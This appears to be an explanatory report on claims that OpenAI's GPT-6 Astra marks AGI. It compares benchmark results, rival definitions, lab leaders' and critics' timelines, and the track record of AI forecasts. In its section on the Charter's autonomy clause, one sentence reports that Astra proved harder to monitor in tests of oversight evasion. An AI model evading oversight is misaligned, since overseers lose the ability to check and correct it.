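| AutomationBench | Automating a workflow with several steps | 41.4% |

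On OSWorld 2.0, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes per task, while Astra took 40 minutes. Astra improved much more in speed than in score. An employer might gladly accept a fast assistant that fails fairly often, as long as someone notices the failures, but that person would still be doing part of the work.

Failures also add up in longer jobs. If a job has ten steps that all have to go right, and an AI gets each one right 80% of the time, it finishes the job correctly with a probability of

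0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or 11%. At 99% per step, the figure is 90%. This assumes that the AI never catches its own mistakes, which is too pessimistic for current models, but it shows why a respectable score on single tasks can go with poor results on a whole workflow.

METR's time horizons from before Astra's release point the same way, since AI could handle much longer tasks at 50% success than at 80%.

### Who says AGI is here, and by what definition

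Brockman didn't define AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. He said that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to "about this model". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared outright that AGI had arrived. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports that Brockman shared Huang's claim and added that people could pick this model, the last one or the next one. Without a definition or a specific model, the claim is hard to refute.

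OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. Days earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term". Until April, the Microsoft contract would have sent any declaration of AGI by OpenAI to an independent panel. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without having to prove that it had arrived.

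Gary Marcus objected that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions". Marcus thinks Astra meets only one or two points of his own ten-point definition. He is right about the missing definitions, but he has a stake in the answer too, because he predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027.

The most telling denial comes from ARC Prize, which called Astra the best model it had ever tested and had good reason to welcome the attention. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". It had said from the start that a perfect score on its games wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It maintained that position when Astra scored 99.9%.

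Astra's standing depends heavily on the definition:

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A wide range of intellectual tasks, at the level of a well-trained person (Cybernews) | Arguably | It doesn't have to do every task |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI's later phrase) | Arguably | It depends how much mathematics counts against office work |
| Any skill a human can learn, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not shown | The games cover only a narrow range of skills |
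| Better than the 90th percentile in every desk job (Forecasting Research Institute) | Very unlikely | It still fails many office tasks |
| HLMI and FAOL (AI Impacts) | No | It can't do physical work |

### The Charter's definition, clause by clause

Under OpenAI's Charter, an AGI has to be "highly autonomous", and it has to "outperform humans" at "most economically valuable work". Brockman helped write the company's founding documents, so it seems fair to judge his claim by this definition.

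Astra comes close to being "highly autonomous". Given a goal, it can research a topic online, update customer records, or install a program and fix what goes wrong, largely without help. But the AutomationBench score suggests that someone who has to check the result can't yet leave it alone for long. Even when a system can work unsupervised, its owner may not trust it to. OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and it later abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

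Whether Astra can "outperform humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. It beats typical members of the public at unfamiliar games, and almost no mathematician could match its FrontierMath score. The published percentages for office work don't show whether it outperforms people, because they come without human scores. Astra's 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam would be better than experienced office workers if they scored only 50%, but far behind them if they scored 95%.

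The claim is weakest on "most economically valuable work". Astra can't do physical work such as laying bricks or nursing a patient, so it can only meet this standard through desk work. If desk work earns 60% of all wages, Astra would need to outperform people at 83% of it (0.5 / 0.6) to outperform them at half of all paid work. Even if desk work earned 80% of wages, Astra would need to outperform people at 62.5% of it. Test scores don't measure what share of paid work Astra can do better than people, but nothing in its office results suggests that it meets the standard yet.

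The economic data give the claim little support either. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Something other than writing code was apparently holding most releases back. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That gap matters a great deal to those people, but it is far from evidence that machines outperform most workers.

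Brockman could reasonably answer that the Charter requires only that a system be able to do the work, and that companies take years to reorganise around a new tool. His answer is stronger because both studies came out before Astra did. But slow adoption can explain the missing economic effects only if other evidence shows that the system can do the work, and so far the best evidence comes from games and mathematics.

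## Dates given by laboratory leaders and prominent scientists

Greg Brockman believes OpenAI has already reached AGI, a view few other well-known people in AI have expressed. The heads of the leading laboratories mostly expect it before 2030, while their best-known critics think it will take until the 2030s or longer. These views differ partly because people define AGI differently. People also disagree about whether today's methods can produce abilities that models still lack, such as learning from experience, and how soon researchers will find new methods if they can't.

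The table turns phrases such as "two to three years" into calendar years, counted from when the person spoke.

| Person | When they said it | Date given | What they expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | January 2026 | End of 2026 | AI smarter than any human |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | February 2026 | February to August 2027 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, if scaling laws hold | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields |
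| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | Better than even odds before 2028 | "Minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks most people can |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | The full range of human cognitive abilities |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | "A few thousand days", perhaps longer | Superintelligence |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 2028 to 2043 | AI smarter than people |
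| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2025 | 2030 to 2045 | AGI |
| Yann LeCun | October 2024 | Several years to a decade, possibly much longer | Human-level AI, by a different method |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About 2035 | AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person |
| Gary Marcus | Spring 2026 | Not this decade | The same as Hassabis |

Some of these dates are old. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, notes in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do generally don't update them. Bengio's range dates from 2023, and the safety report he chaired in 2026 treats anything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration by 2030 as plausible.

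The dates for Musk and Suleyman come from TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), which isn't a strong source. For example, it gives the 2023 AI Impacts forecast as 2040, but the correct year is 2047.

### Hassabis's date moved out and came back

Hassabis has given dates often enough for outsiders to follow how they changed.

| When | What he said | Years this implies |
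|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| June 2025 | Perhaps a 50% chance within five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| Spring 2026 | "2030 plus or minus a year" | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

Hassabis gave the first date in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*. The second comes from another interview, reported by the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ in *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes both dates from the first half of 2026, and *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (Tom's Guide, 2026) reports the other two.

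In January 2025 Hassabis said AGI was three to five years away, and in October 2026 he said two to three years. Both forecasts point to the end of this decade, so his expected date has barely changed overall. It did move closer during 2026, and in October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine, "I'm updating nearer and nearer".

Repeatedly moving a predicted date earlier is also odd. FutureSearch points out that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Someone who expects to move their date earlier again next year already has a reason to move it now.

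It is unclear whether Hassabis still means the same thing by AGI. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz that an AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". It would have to invent a theory as new as general relativity, or a new genre of art as Picasso did. He also included physical intelligence, and said that robots were still far from matching athletes. Marcus agreed with all of this and took it as proof that Hassabis's later, more optimistic date was wrong.

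Accounts of the October interview mention science but not robots. Hassabis suggested testing whether an AI could reproduce one of Einstein's breakthroughs using only what people knew beforehand. According to The Free Press Journal (2026), the AI would get knowledge up to 1911 and have to derive general relativity. In Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), it would get knowledge up to 1901 and have to reach Einstein's discoveries of 1905.

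Either version would be hard to run. A laboratory would have to train a model only on text from before the cutoff, a tiny fraction of what today's models learn from. If the model failed, it might have had too little text to become competent at anything, let alone physics.

### What the other leaders have said

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, has changed his date the least. In October 2023 he said there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, but that he wouldn't be surprised if it hadn't happened by then. He had published that forecast on his blog at the end of 2011, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*.

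Shane Legg repeated his 50% estimate in December 2025 for "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Under his unusually demanding test, the system must pass a broad set of such tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its inner workings must fail to find a weak point after months of searching. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects "full AGI", which would cover the most exceptional human achievements, three to six years later. In November 2026 he raised his estimate slightly, giving minimal AGI better than even odds of arriving before 2028.

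A date that stays put for 14 years isn't the same as a forecast that stays put. Imagine that in 2011 Legg had given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 50% chance by 2028. Once 2025 had passed without it, his original forecast would have given only

(50 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 37.5%

for 2028. To keep saying 50%, he must have become more confident along the way, or started to expect something easier. "Minimal AGI" does sound easier than human-level AI.

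Amodei's date has moved a little later. At Davos in January 2025, he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or between January 2027 and January 2028, according to The Free Press Journal. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer", which from June 2026 means mid-2027 to mid-2028. His definition of powerful AI, from a 2024 essay, includes working on its own for days or weeks at whatever a person could do at a computer, but doesn't require a body.

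Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026. At Davos this January, he said that if xAI could build enough infrastructure, AGI would come by the end of the year, which is now weeks away.

Altman has given the least definite dates. In 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days off but could take longer, as Exame's *5 vezes que Sam Altman chamou atenção* (2026) recounts. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. Heath reported for The Verge that in December 2024 Altman guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people thought "and it will matter much less".

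A month later he called AGI "a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*. By July 2026 he was saying that the singularity, the point at which AI outruns human intelligence, had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). At an Amazon conference in December, he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027 but gave no date for AGI, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He has been consistently optimistic, but forecasters can't check his claim that the singularity is here.

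### The case for AGI within a few years

Amodei's main argument is that AI has improved predictably with computing power for over a decade, so people who expect the improvement to stop need a reason. In 2020 he and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how well language models predicted text. If L is a model's average error and C is the computing power used to train it, they found roughly

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

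as long as the model and its training data grow to match. Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89.

Ten times the computing power improves prediction by only 11%, but small gains in prediction have gone along with large gains in usefulness, perhaps because predicting the next line of a proof or a program eventually requires some grasp of mathematics or software. OpenAI's leaders seem to believe this. They want laboratories to compare models by perplexity, which is e^L and roughly measures how many equally likely continuations a model is choosing among. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them calling perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

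Amodei claims more than the 2020 paper showed. He writes that scaling laws predict an exponential increase in "general cognitive capabilities", but the paper's formula covers only a model's error in predicting text. Nobody has a formula for working out from that error whether a model can do a job such as running a purchasing department.

The second argument is that AI has already gone from answering questions to doing long tasks. In May, Hassabis described today's agents as essentially a practice run for AGI, and Tom's Guide attributes part of his new confidence to them. METR's estimates support him, showing that AI's time horizon grew from minutes to at least 16 hours within about three years.

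Laboratory leaders also see AI helping to build its successor. Anthropic states in the prospectus for its stock market listing that each version of Claude directly speeds up development of the next, and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain"* (2026). This is the strongest of the arguments, because it doesn't depend on anyone knowing today how to fix a model's weaknesses. If AI can soon do the work of thousands of good researchers, problems that would have taken people ten years might take two.

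This argument also has the biggest gap, because writing code is only part of research. METR found that AI at Anthropic still needed people for the most important parts of training a model.

### What today's models can't do

People who expect a longer wait usually point first to how language models learn. A company trains a model once, at enormous cost, and the numbers that store what it learned in training then stay fixed. The model can use new information while that information is in its context window, the text it can process at one time. When the conversation ends, anything the model worked out is lost unless a program has saved notes for the next one.

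People learn most of what makes them valuable at work on the job, from mistakes that nobody wrote down, so notes alone can't replace that experience. Engineers can't simply keep training an AI model as it works to give it the same kind of learning, because new training tends to damage what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Some skeptics go further and argue that general intelligence is the ability to learn new skills quickly, rather than a large stock of skills learned slowly. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in a few dozen hours. On this view, a model that passes every exam after training on a huge number of examples for each may be no closer to AGI than one that passes half of them.

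Written notes may be a good enough form of memory. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its own reasoning between moves, so what looked like a limit of the model was partly a limit of the software around it. But each game is short, and while notes work well for facts and rules, they work less well for skills such as playing the violin.

Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who also led Tesla's self-driving programme, shares the worry about learning and also worries about reliability. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described a "march of nines". The first nine is getting a system to work 90% of the time, and each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about as much work again. He had taken a flawless ride in a self-driving car more than a decade earlier, but the cars were still unavailable in most places.

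By his reasoning, even steady progress means a long wait. If each nine took two years, a system that was right 90% of the time today would need six years to reach 99.99%. Some jobs need fewer nines than driving, where a wrong turn can kill someone. An editor can fix a wrong paragraph in a draft in a minute, so AI could take over a good deal of office work long before it matched a driver's safety record.

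### LeCun's objection to language models

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, thinks large language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, even with better memory or greater reliability. The French magazine Alliancy quoted him in September 2026 calling them "not a viable path".

One of his arguments compares a model with a small child. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In his talks LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which gives

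16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

or about as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. Yet the child understands that a cup falls when you let go of it, and the model has only read about it. LeCun concludes that text contains too little information about how the world works.

The byte count is less convincing than it looks. Most of what the optic nerve carries is repetitive, because a nursery wall looks much the same from one second to the next. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still grow up intelligent. Companies also now train their models on images and video, so "language model" is becoming an outdated name for the systems he criticizes.

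His second argument is about errors. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the basis for the next. If every piece has a chance e of sending the answer off course, and the model never recovers, an answer of n pieces stays right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 pieces and less than 0.01% for 10,000.

LeCun's argument assumes that a model cannot recover from its mistakes, which is too strong. Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of code, which would be practically impossible if its mistakes simply piled up. Claude had a program that could check each step, so the proof doesn't show that a model can catch its own mistakes where no such program exists, such as in a negotiation.

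His third and most serious argument is about planning. To plan, an agent needs to predict the results of different actions, and LeCun doesn't think that predicting text teaches a machine to do this reliably in the physical world. He proposes "world models", which learn mainly from video and other sensory data. They predict an abstract summary of the next moment, such as that the cup will be on the floor, because predicting every pixel is hopeless. If he is right, language models could keep improving at mathematics and programming for years and still be unable to do physical work such as plumbing.

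That would rule out AGI for anyone whose definition includes physical work. It matters much less for Amodei's powerful AI, which would do all its work through a computer.

### The same gaps and an earlier date

Hassabis accepts most of the skeptics' list. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said that continual learning "has not been cracked yet" and that AGI would probably need one or two more big breakthroughs, such as in memory and long-term planning. In April he still named continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems, and he thinks AI also has to become more consistent.

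Hassabis disagrees with LeCun about the role of existing models. He is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they will be enough on their own. He therefore expects researchers to add the missing parts to these models, whereas LeCun expects them to build a different kind of system.

How can he accept the gaps and still give a date of 2028 or 2029? It depends on how quickly breakthroughs come. Say AGI needs two of them, researchers look for both at once, and each has the same chance p of arriving in any year. The chance of having both after t years is

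(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)²

If p is 40%, this reaches one half after about 2.4 years, which fits Hassabis's latest date. If p is 10%, it takes almost 12 years, a little longer than Karpathy's decade. Two people who agree completely about what AI can't do can therefore give dates for AGI nearly ten years apart if they choose different values of p.

Nobody can measure p, because the field has had only a few major advances and people disagree about which ones were major. Hassabis can point out that far more money and talent go into the search now than ever before. But he also co-founded one of the few organisations that might succeed and still leads it, and founders tend to be optimistic about their projects.

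### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Laboratory heads have seen models that the public hasn't, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that this has mattered. But it probably puts them only months ahead. Seeing next spring's model helps someone predict the state of AI at the end of 2027, but is of very little use for predicting whether continual learning will take three years or ten.

Their financial interests are very large. Anthropic listed its shares in November, after an offering that the Daily Caller News Foundation valued at $1.45 trillion in *Mind-Merging With Machines By 2040 Was Reportedly Once The Plan*. Afifi-Sabet (2026) expects OpenAI to follow in 2027, in *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Such companies are worth more to investors who expect AGI soon. For an investor who wants a 15% annual return, the profits from AGI are worth about three times as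 much today if they start in two years instead of ten.

Futurism also wrote in early 2025 that Altman's confidence about building AGI "dovetails perfectly" with OpenAI's need for more money and computing power. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) noted that OpenAI published many scores when it launched GPT-6 Astra and Brockman welcomed the AGI era, but none for GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The omission doesn't prove that the score was bad, but OpenAI chose which evidence people would see.

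Motives other than money also affect what laboratory leaders say. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to get governments, economists and the public to take AGI seriously. That may be a good cause, but it makes his statements harder to use as forecasts.

Still, the simplest version of the charge, that leaders invent early dates to raise money, doesn't fit their record very well. Hassabis moved his date later during 2025, in the middle of an investment boom, and FutureSearch's chart shows Amodei doing the same. The New York Times found that Amodei was telling a friend in 2007, long before he had anything to sell, that the singularity would arrive by 2040. Legg's forecast of 2028 dates from 2011, when DeepMind was a year-old startup that Google hadn't yet bought. These people believed in AGI first and started companies because of it. So investors' money probably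 didn't create their optimism, though people who have spent 15 years on an idea aren't neutral judges of it.

The critics have interests too. LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, a company that develops world models, and he can raise money for it more easily if investors believe that language models have reached a dead end. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, and much of his reputation depends on scaling failing.

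Hinton and Bengio have fewer commercial reasons to favor a particular date. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, and Bengio runs a nonprofit that works on safer AI, although donors presumably give more to such work when AGI seems close. Both gave a range of five to 20 years, which is closer to what the evidence supports than "two to three years".

Agreement among these people should count for less than it seems. FutureSearch compared forecasters who had published at least two precise dates for the automation of most purely cognitive labour. Most of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, and everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They were all reacting to the same few model releases, much like the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey after ChatGPT came out.

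### Where the definitions differ and where the people do

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. Legg forecast minimal AGI by 2028, while Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away, or between 2031 and 2036. Hassabis was describing what Legg calls full AGI, which includes the greatest achievements of scientists and artists. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, or between 2031 and 2034 on his central date, so the two men, interviewed about a month apart, closely agreed.

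Hassabis has since shortened his forecast to two to three years. If he still means full AGI, his forecast is now much earlier than the one Legg gave last December, and he expects machines to produce new theories of physics before the end of 2029. If he means something closer to minimal AGI, his forecast has changed much less than the headlines suggest.

Even LeCun once roughly agreed with Altman about the date. In October 2024 he wrote on X that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and that Altman's estimate of a few thousand days was about the same. He added that it could take much longer, as things in AI usually do. He and Altman mainly disagreed about whether OpenAI was building the right kind of machine.

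Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun would disagree about how to reach AGI whatever terms they used. Amodei thinks the present method will probably be enough, Hassabis thinks it needs one or two additions, and LeCun thinks it is the wrong method. Marcus's forecast also suggests that the disagreement is not just about definitions, because he uses Hassabis's definition word for word and still expects no AGI this decade.

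Karpathy and Amodei also nearly contradict each other, and no definition of AGI would make both of them right. Karpathy's standard is somewhat higher, since he requires AI to handle any economically valuable task and Amodei requires only most intellectual fields. But in late 2025 Karpathy thought agents would probably need about ten years to work well enough to replace an ordinary employee, while Amodei expects them to outdo Nobel Prize winners by mid-2028.

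## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Karpathy's and Amodei's AGI forecasts contradict each other, but nobody can score them before 2028 unless AGI arrives sooner. One result would still be weak evidence of anyone's skill. Testing a forecaster's probabilities means checking whether events they gave a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. That takes dozens of events, and AGI will arrive at most once. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

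People can check old predictions of human-level AI whose dates have passed, and recent predictions about nearer events such as test scores and company revenue. The famous old predictions gave dates that were far too early. Since 2025, most forecasters have underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but have correctly expected little change in the wider economy. Whether they also expect AGI too late depends largely on whether AGI is more like a high test score or a change in the economy.

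### Early predictions of human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be able "within twenty years" to do "any work that a man can do". Writers often date the prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early predictions for Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960. Machines could not do all human work by 1980 or by 1985.

Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate how bold Simon was, because Simon also expected humans to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. This defence is only partial, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, if the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Simon could therefore expect people to keep driving bulldozers while believing that machines would be able to do it. He had also predicted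 in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40 years for one to beat the reigning champion in a match.

Marvin Minsky of MIT may never have made an even more famous prediction attributed to him. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, quoted him as expecting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said Darrach had made the quote up. The article does contain startling errors. It calls Alan Turing "Ronald", and claims that a robot at Stanford could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to a historian Muehlhauser cites, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. But Minsky was certainly an optimist. In 1967 he wrote that people would substantially solve the problem of creating AI "within a generation".

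I. J. Good, who proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, repeatedly revised his forecast. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he guessed that the explosion would come in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1994, give or take ten years.

The field as a whole was more cautious than its most quoted members. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them in more than 50 years. Hardly anyone claimed that such computers existed when the 50 years ended in 2022, so the largest group was right and about 59% of the respondents were too early.

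People at the time would have struggled to know whose forecasts to trust. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming concepts. Some of the organisers had built working computers or programming languages. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade, and it did. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) conclude in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that by all reasonable measures the organisers should have been much more reliable than Dreyfus.

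Armstrong and colleagues attribute much of the problem to a lack of feedback. Experts tend to judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive may die before the predicted date, whereas a weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day.

### Always 20 years away

Good's three forecasts put the event 20, 16 and 24 years ahead. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines 257 predictions about AI made between 1950 and 2012, which two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had gathered. Of the 95 that gave a timeline, more than a third also put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those whose dates were still in the future, which is a good reason to distrust them all.

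But a wait that never shrinks isn't always a mistake. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery that has the same chance h of happening in any year. The wait for an even chance is then

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h)

which is about 20 years if h is 3.4%. As long as nobody makes the discovery, the answer is still 20 years a decade later. Armstrong and colleagues draw a similar distinction between problems that yield to hard work, which people can schedule fairly well, and problems that need a new insight. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, which was unsolved when they wrote.

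Another finding in Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was based on an error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread spreadsheet column, which apparently recorded how each person had arrived at a date, such as by a model or by appeal to expert authority, rather than whether the person was an expert. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and noted that Katja Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

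Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

He still saw a clear tendency towards 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. However, this range is 15 years wide and contains about the same share of predictions as the original ten-year range, so the clustering looks looser than it did in 2012. The clustering is strongest among people who work specifically on AGI, who may have chosen that work because they already thought AGI was fairly close.

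Muehlhauser also objects that about 70% of the predictions come from three small circles: the first AI scientists, a tight-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The 95 predictions therefore represent far fewer than 95 independent opinions. They are a reason to ask what a forecast of "20 years" is based on, but not a strong enough reason to reject it.

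### Forecasts that were too slow

Predictions about nearer milestones provide the feedback that the early forecasters lacked. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers about 32 of them. After ChatGPT came out, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events and judged them "just right" overall, but Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both could be true because the milestones ranged from writing school essays to folding laundry, and researchers who predicted language milestones too late and robotics milestones too early would look accurate on average.

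Forecasters also predicted AI progress in 2025 fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to a survey expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity test Cybench. On OSWorld, which tests computer use, respondents expected 60%. Epoch AI first reported a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecasters' error.

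In October 2026 Todd reviewed the previous 18 months and found much larger errors. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it. Company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, though only slightly.

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
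| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (median expert, late 2025) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| 80% time horizon (median superforecaster, spring 2026) | 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty (median researcher, December 2024) | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

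Todd made his FrontierMath forecast on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where he was more optimistic than most members. Yet the respondents in Epoch AI's account had expected a score of 40% a year sooner than Todd expected 32%. So forecasters could predict scores on this test roughly correctly, at least one year ahead.

The panel's worst forecast was for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The experts answered between 20 November and 20 December 2025, and soon afterwards GPT-5.2 reached the score that the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its experts were "substantially underestimating" progress.

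But a reader pointed out under the institute's post that the hard section had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and the experts' 14% means about two. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems. The new model therefore added two problems to those AI had already solved. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight problems if he means the same section.

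The time horizon forecasts became outdated almost as quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. That exceeded the public's year-end forecast, and the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was only 10% higher. If the horizon doubled every four months from then on, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December, so even Todd's forecast of six hours could be too low.

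The mathematics forecast was off by far more. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the researchers answered, and about 28 years before their median date. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast for solving long-standing mathematical problems was 27 years, or about 2050. If the two figures are comparable, researchers moved to a later date shortly before it happened. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of managing it by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

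Todd gives two explanations for his errors. When he made his early forecasts, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. If the best score on a test is now 5%, a forecaster who expects five more points every four months will predict 20% after a year, but a score that doubles every four months will reach 40%.

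The institute's other accuracy checks support Todd's view of which way the forecasts erred. Its September 2025 paper found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading. His ranking of the groups is less well supported, because in spring 2026 superforecasters expected a slightly longer time horizon than experts did, which was slightly closer to the actual result.

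Superforecasters have done poorly at forecasting AI, although they earned their name for accuracy. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which they judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That shows real skill, but at a range of less than a year, and AGI forecasts look decades ahead.

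The same article suggests a way to get feedback sooner. In September 2026 an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal forecasting competition for the first time. Unlike a person, such a system can retry a question using only the information available at an earlier date, so its developers can see which methods would have worked. In principle, they could ask it to forecast the AI progress of 2026 from what people knew in 2020, though they would have to make sure it hadn't learned the answers in training.

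### Dates that came too early

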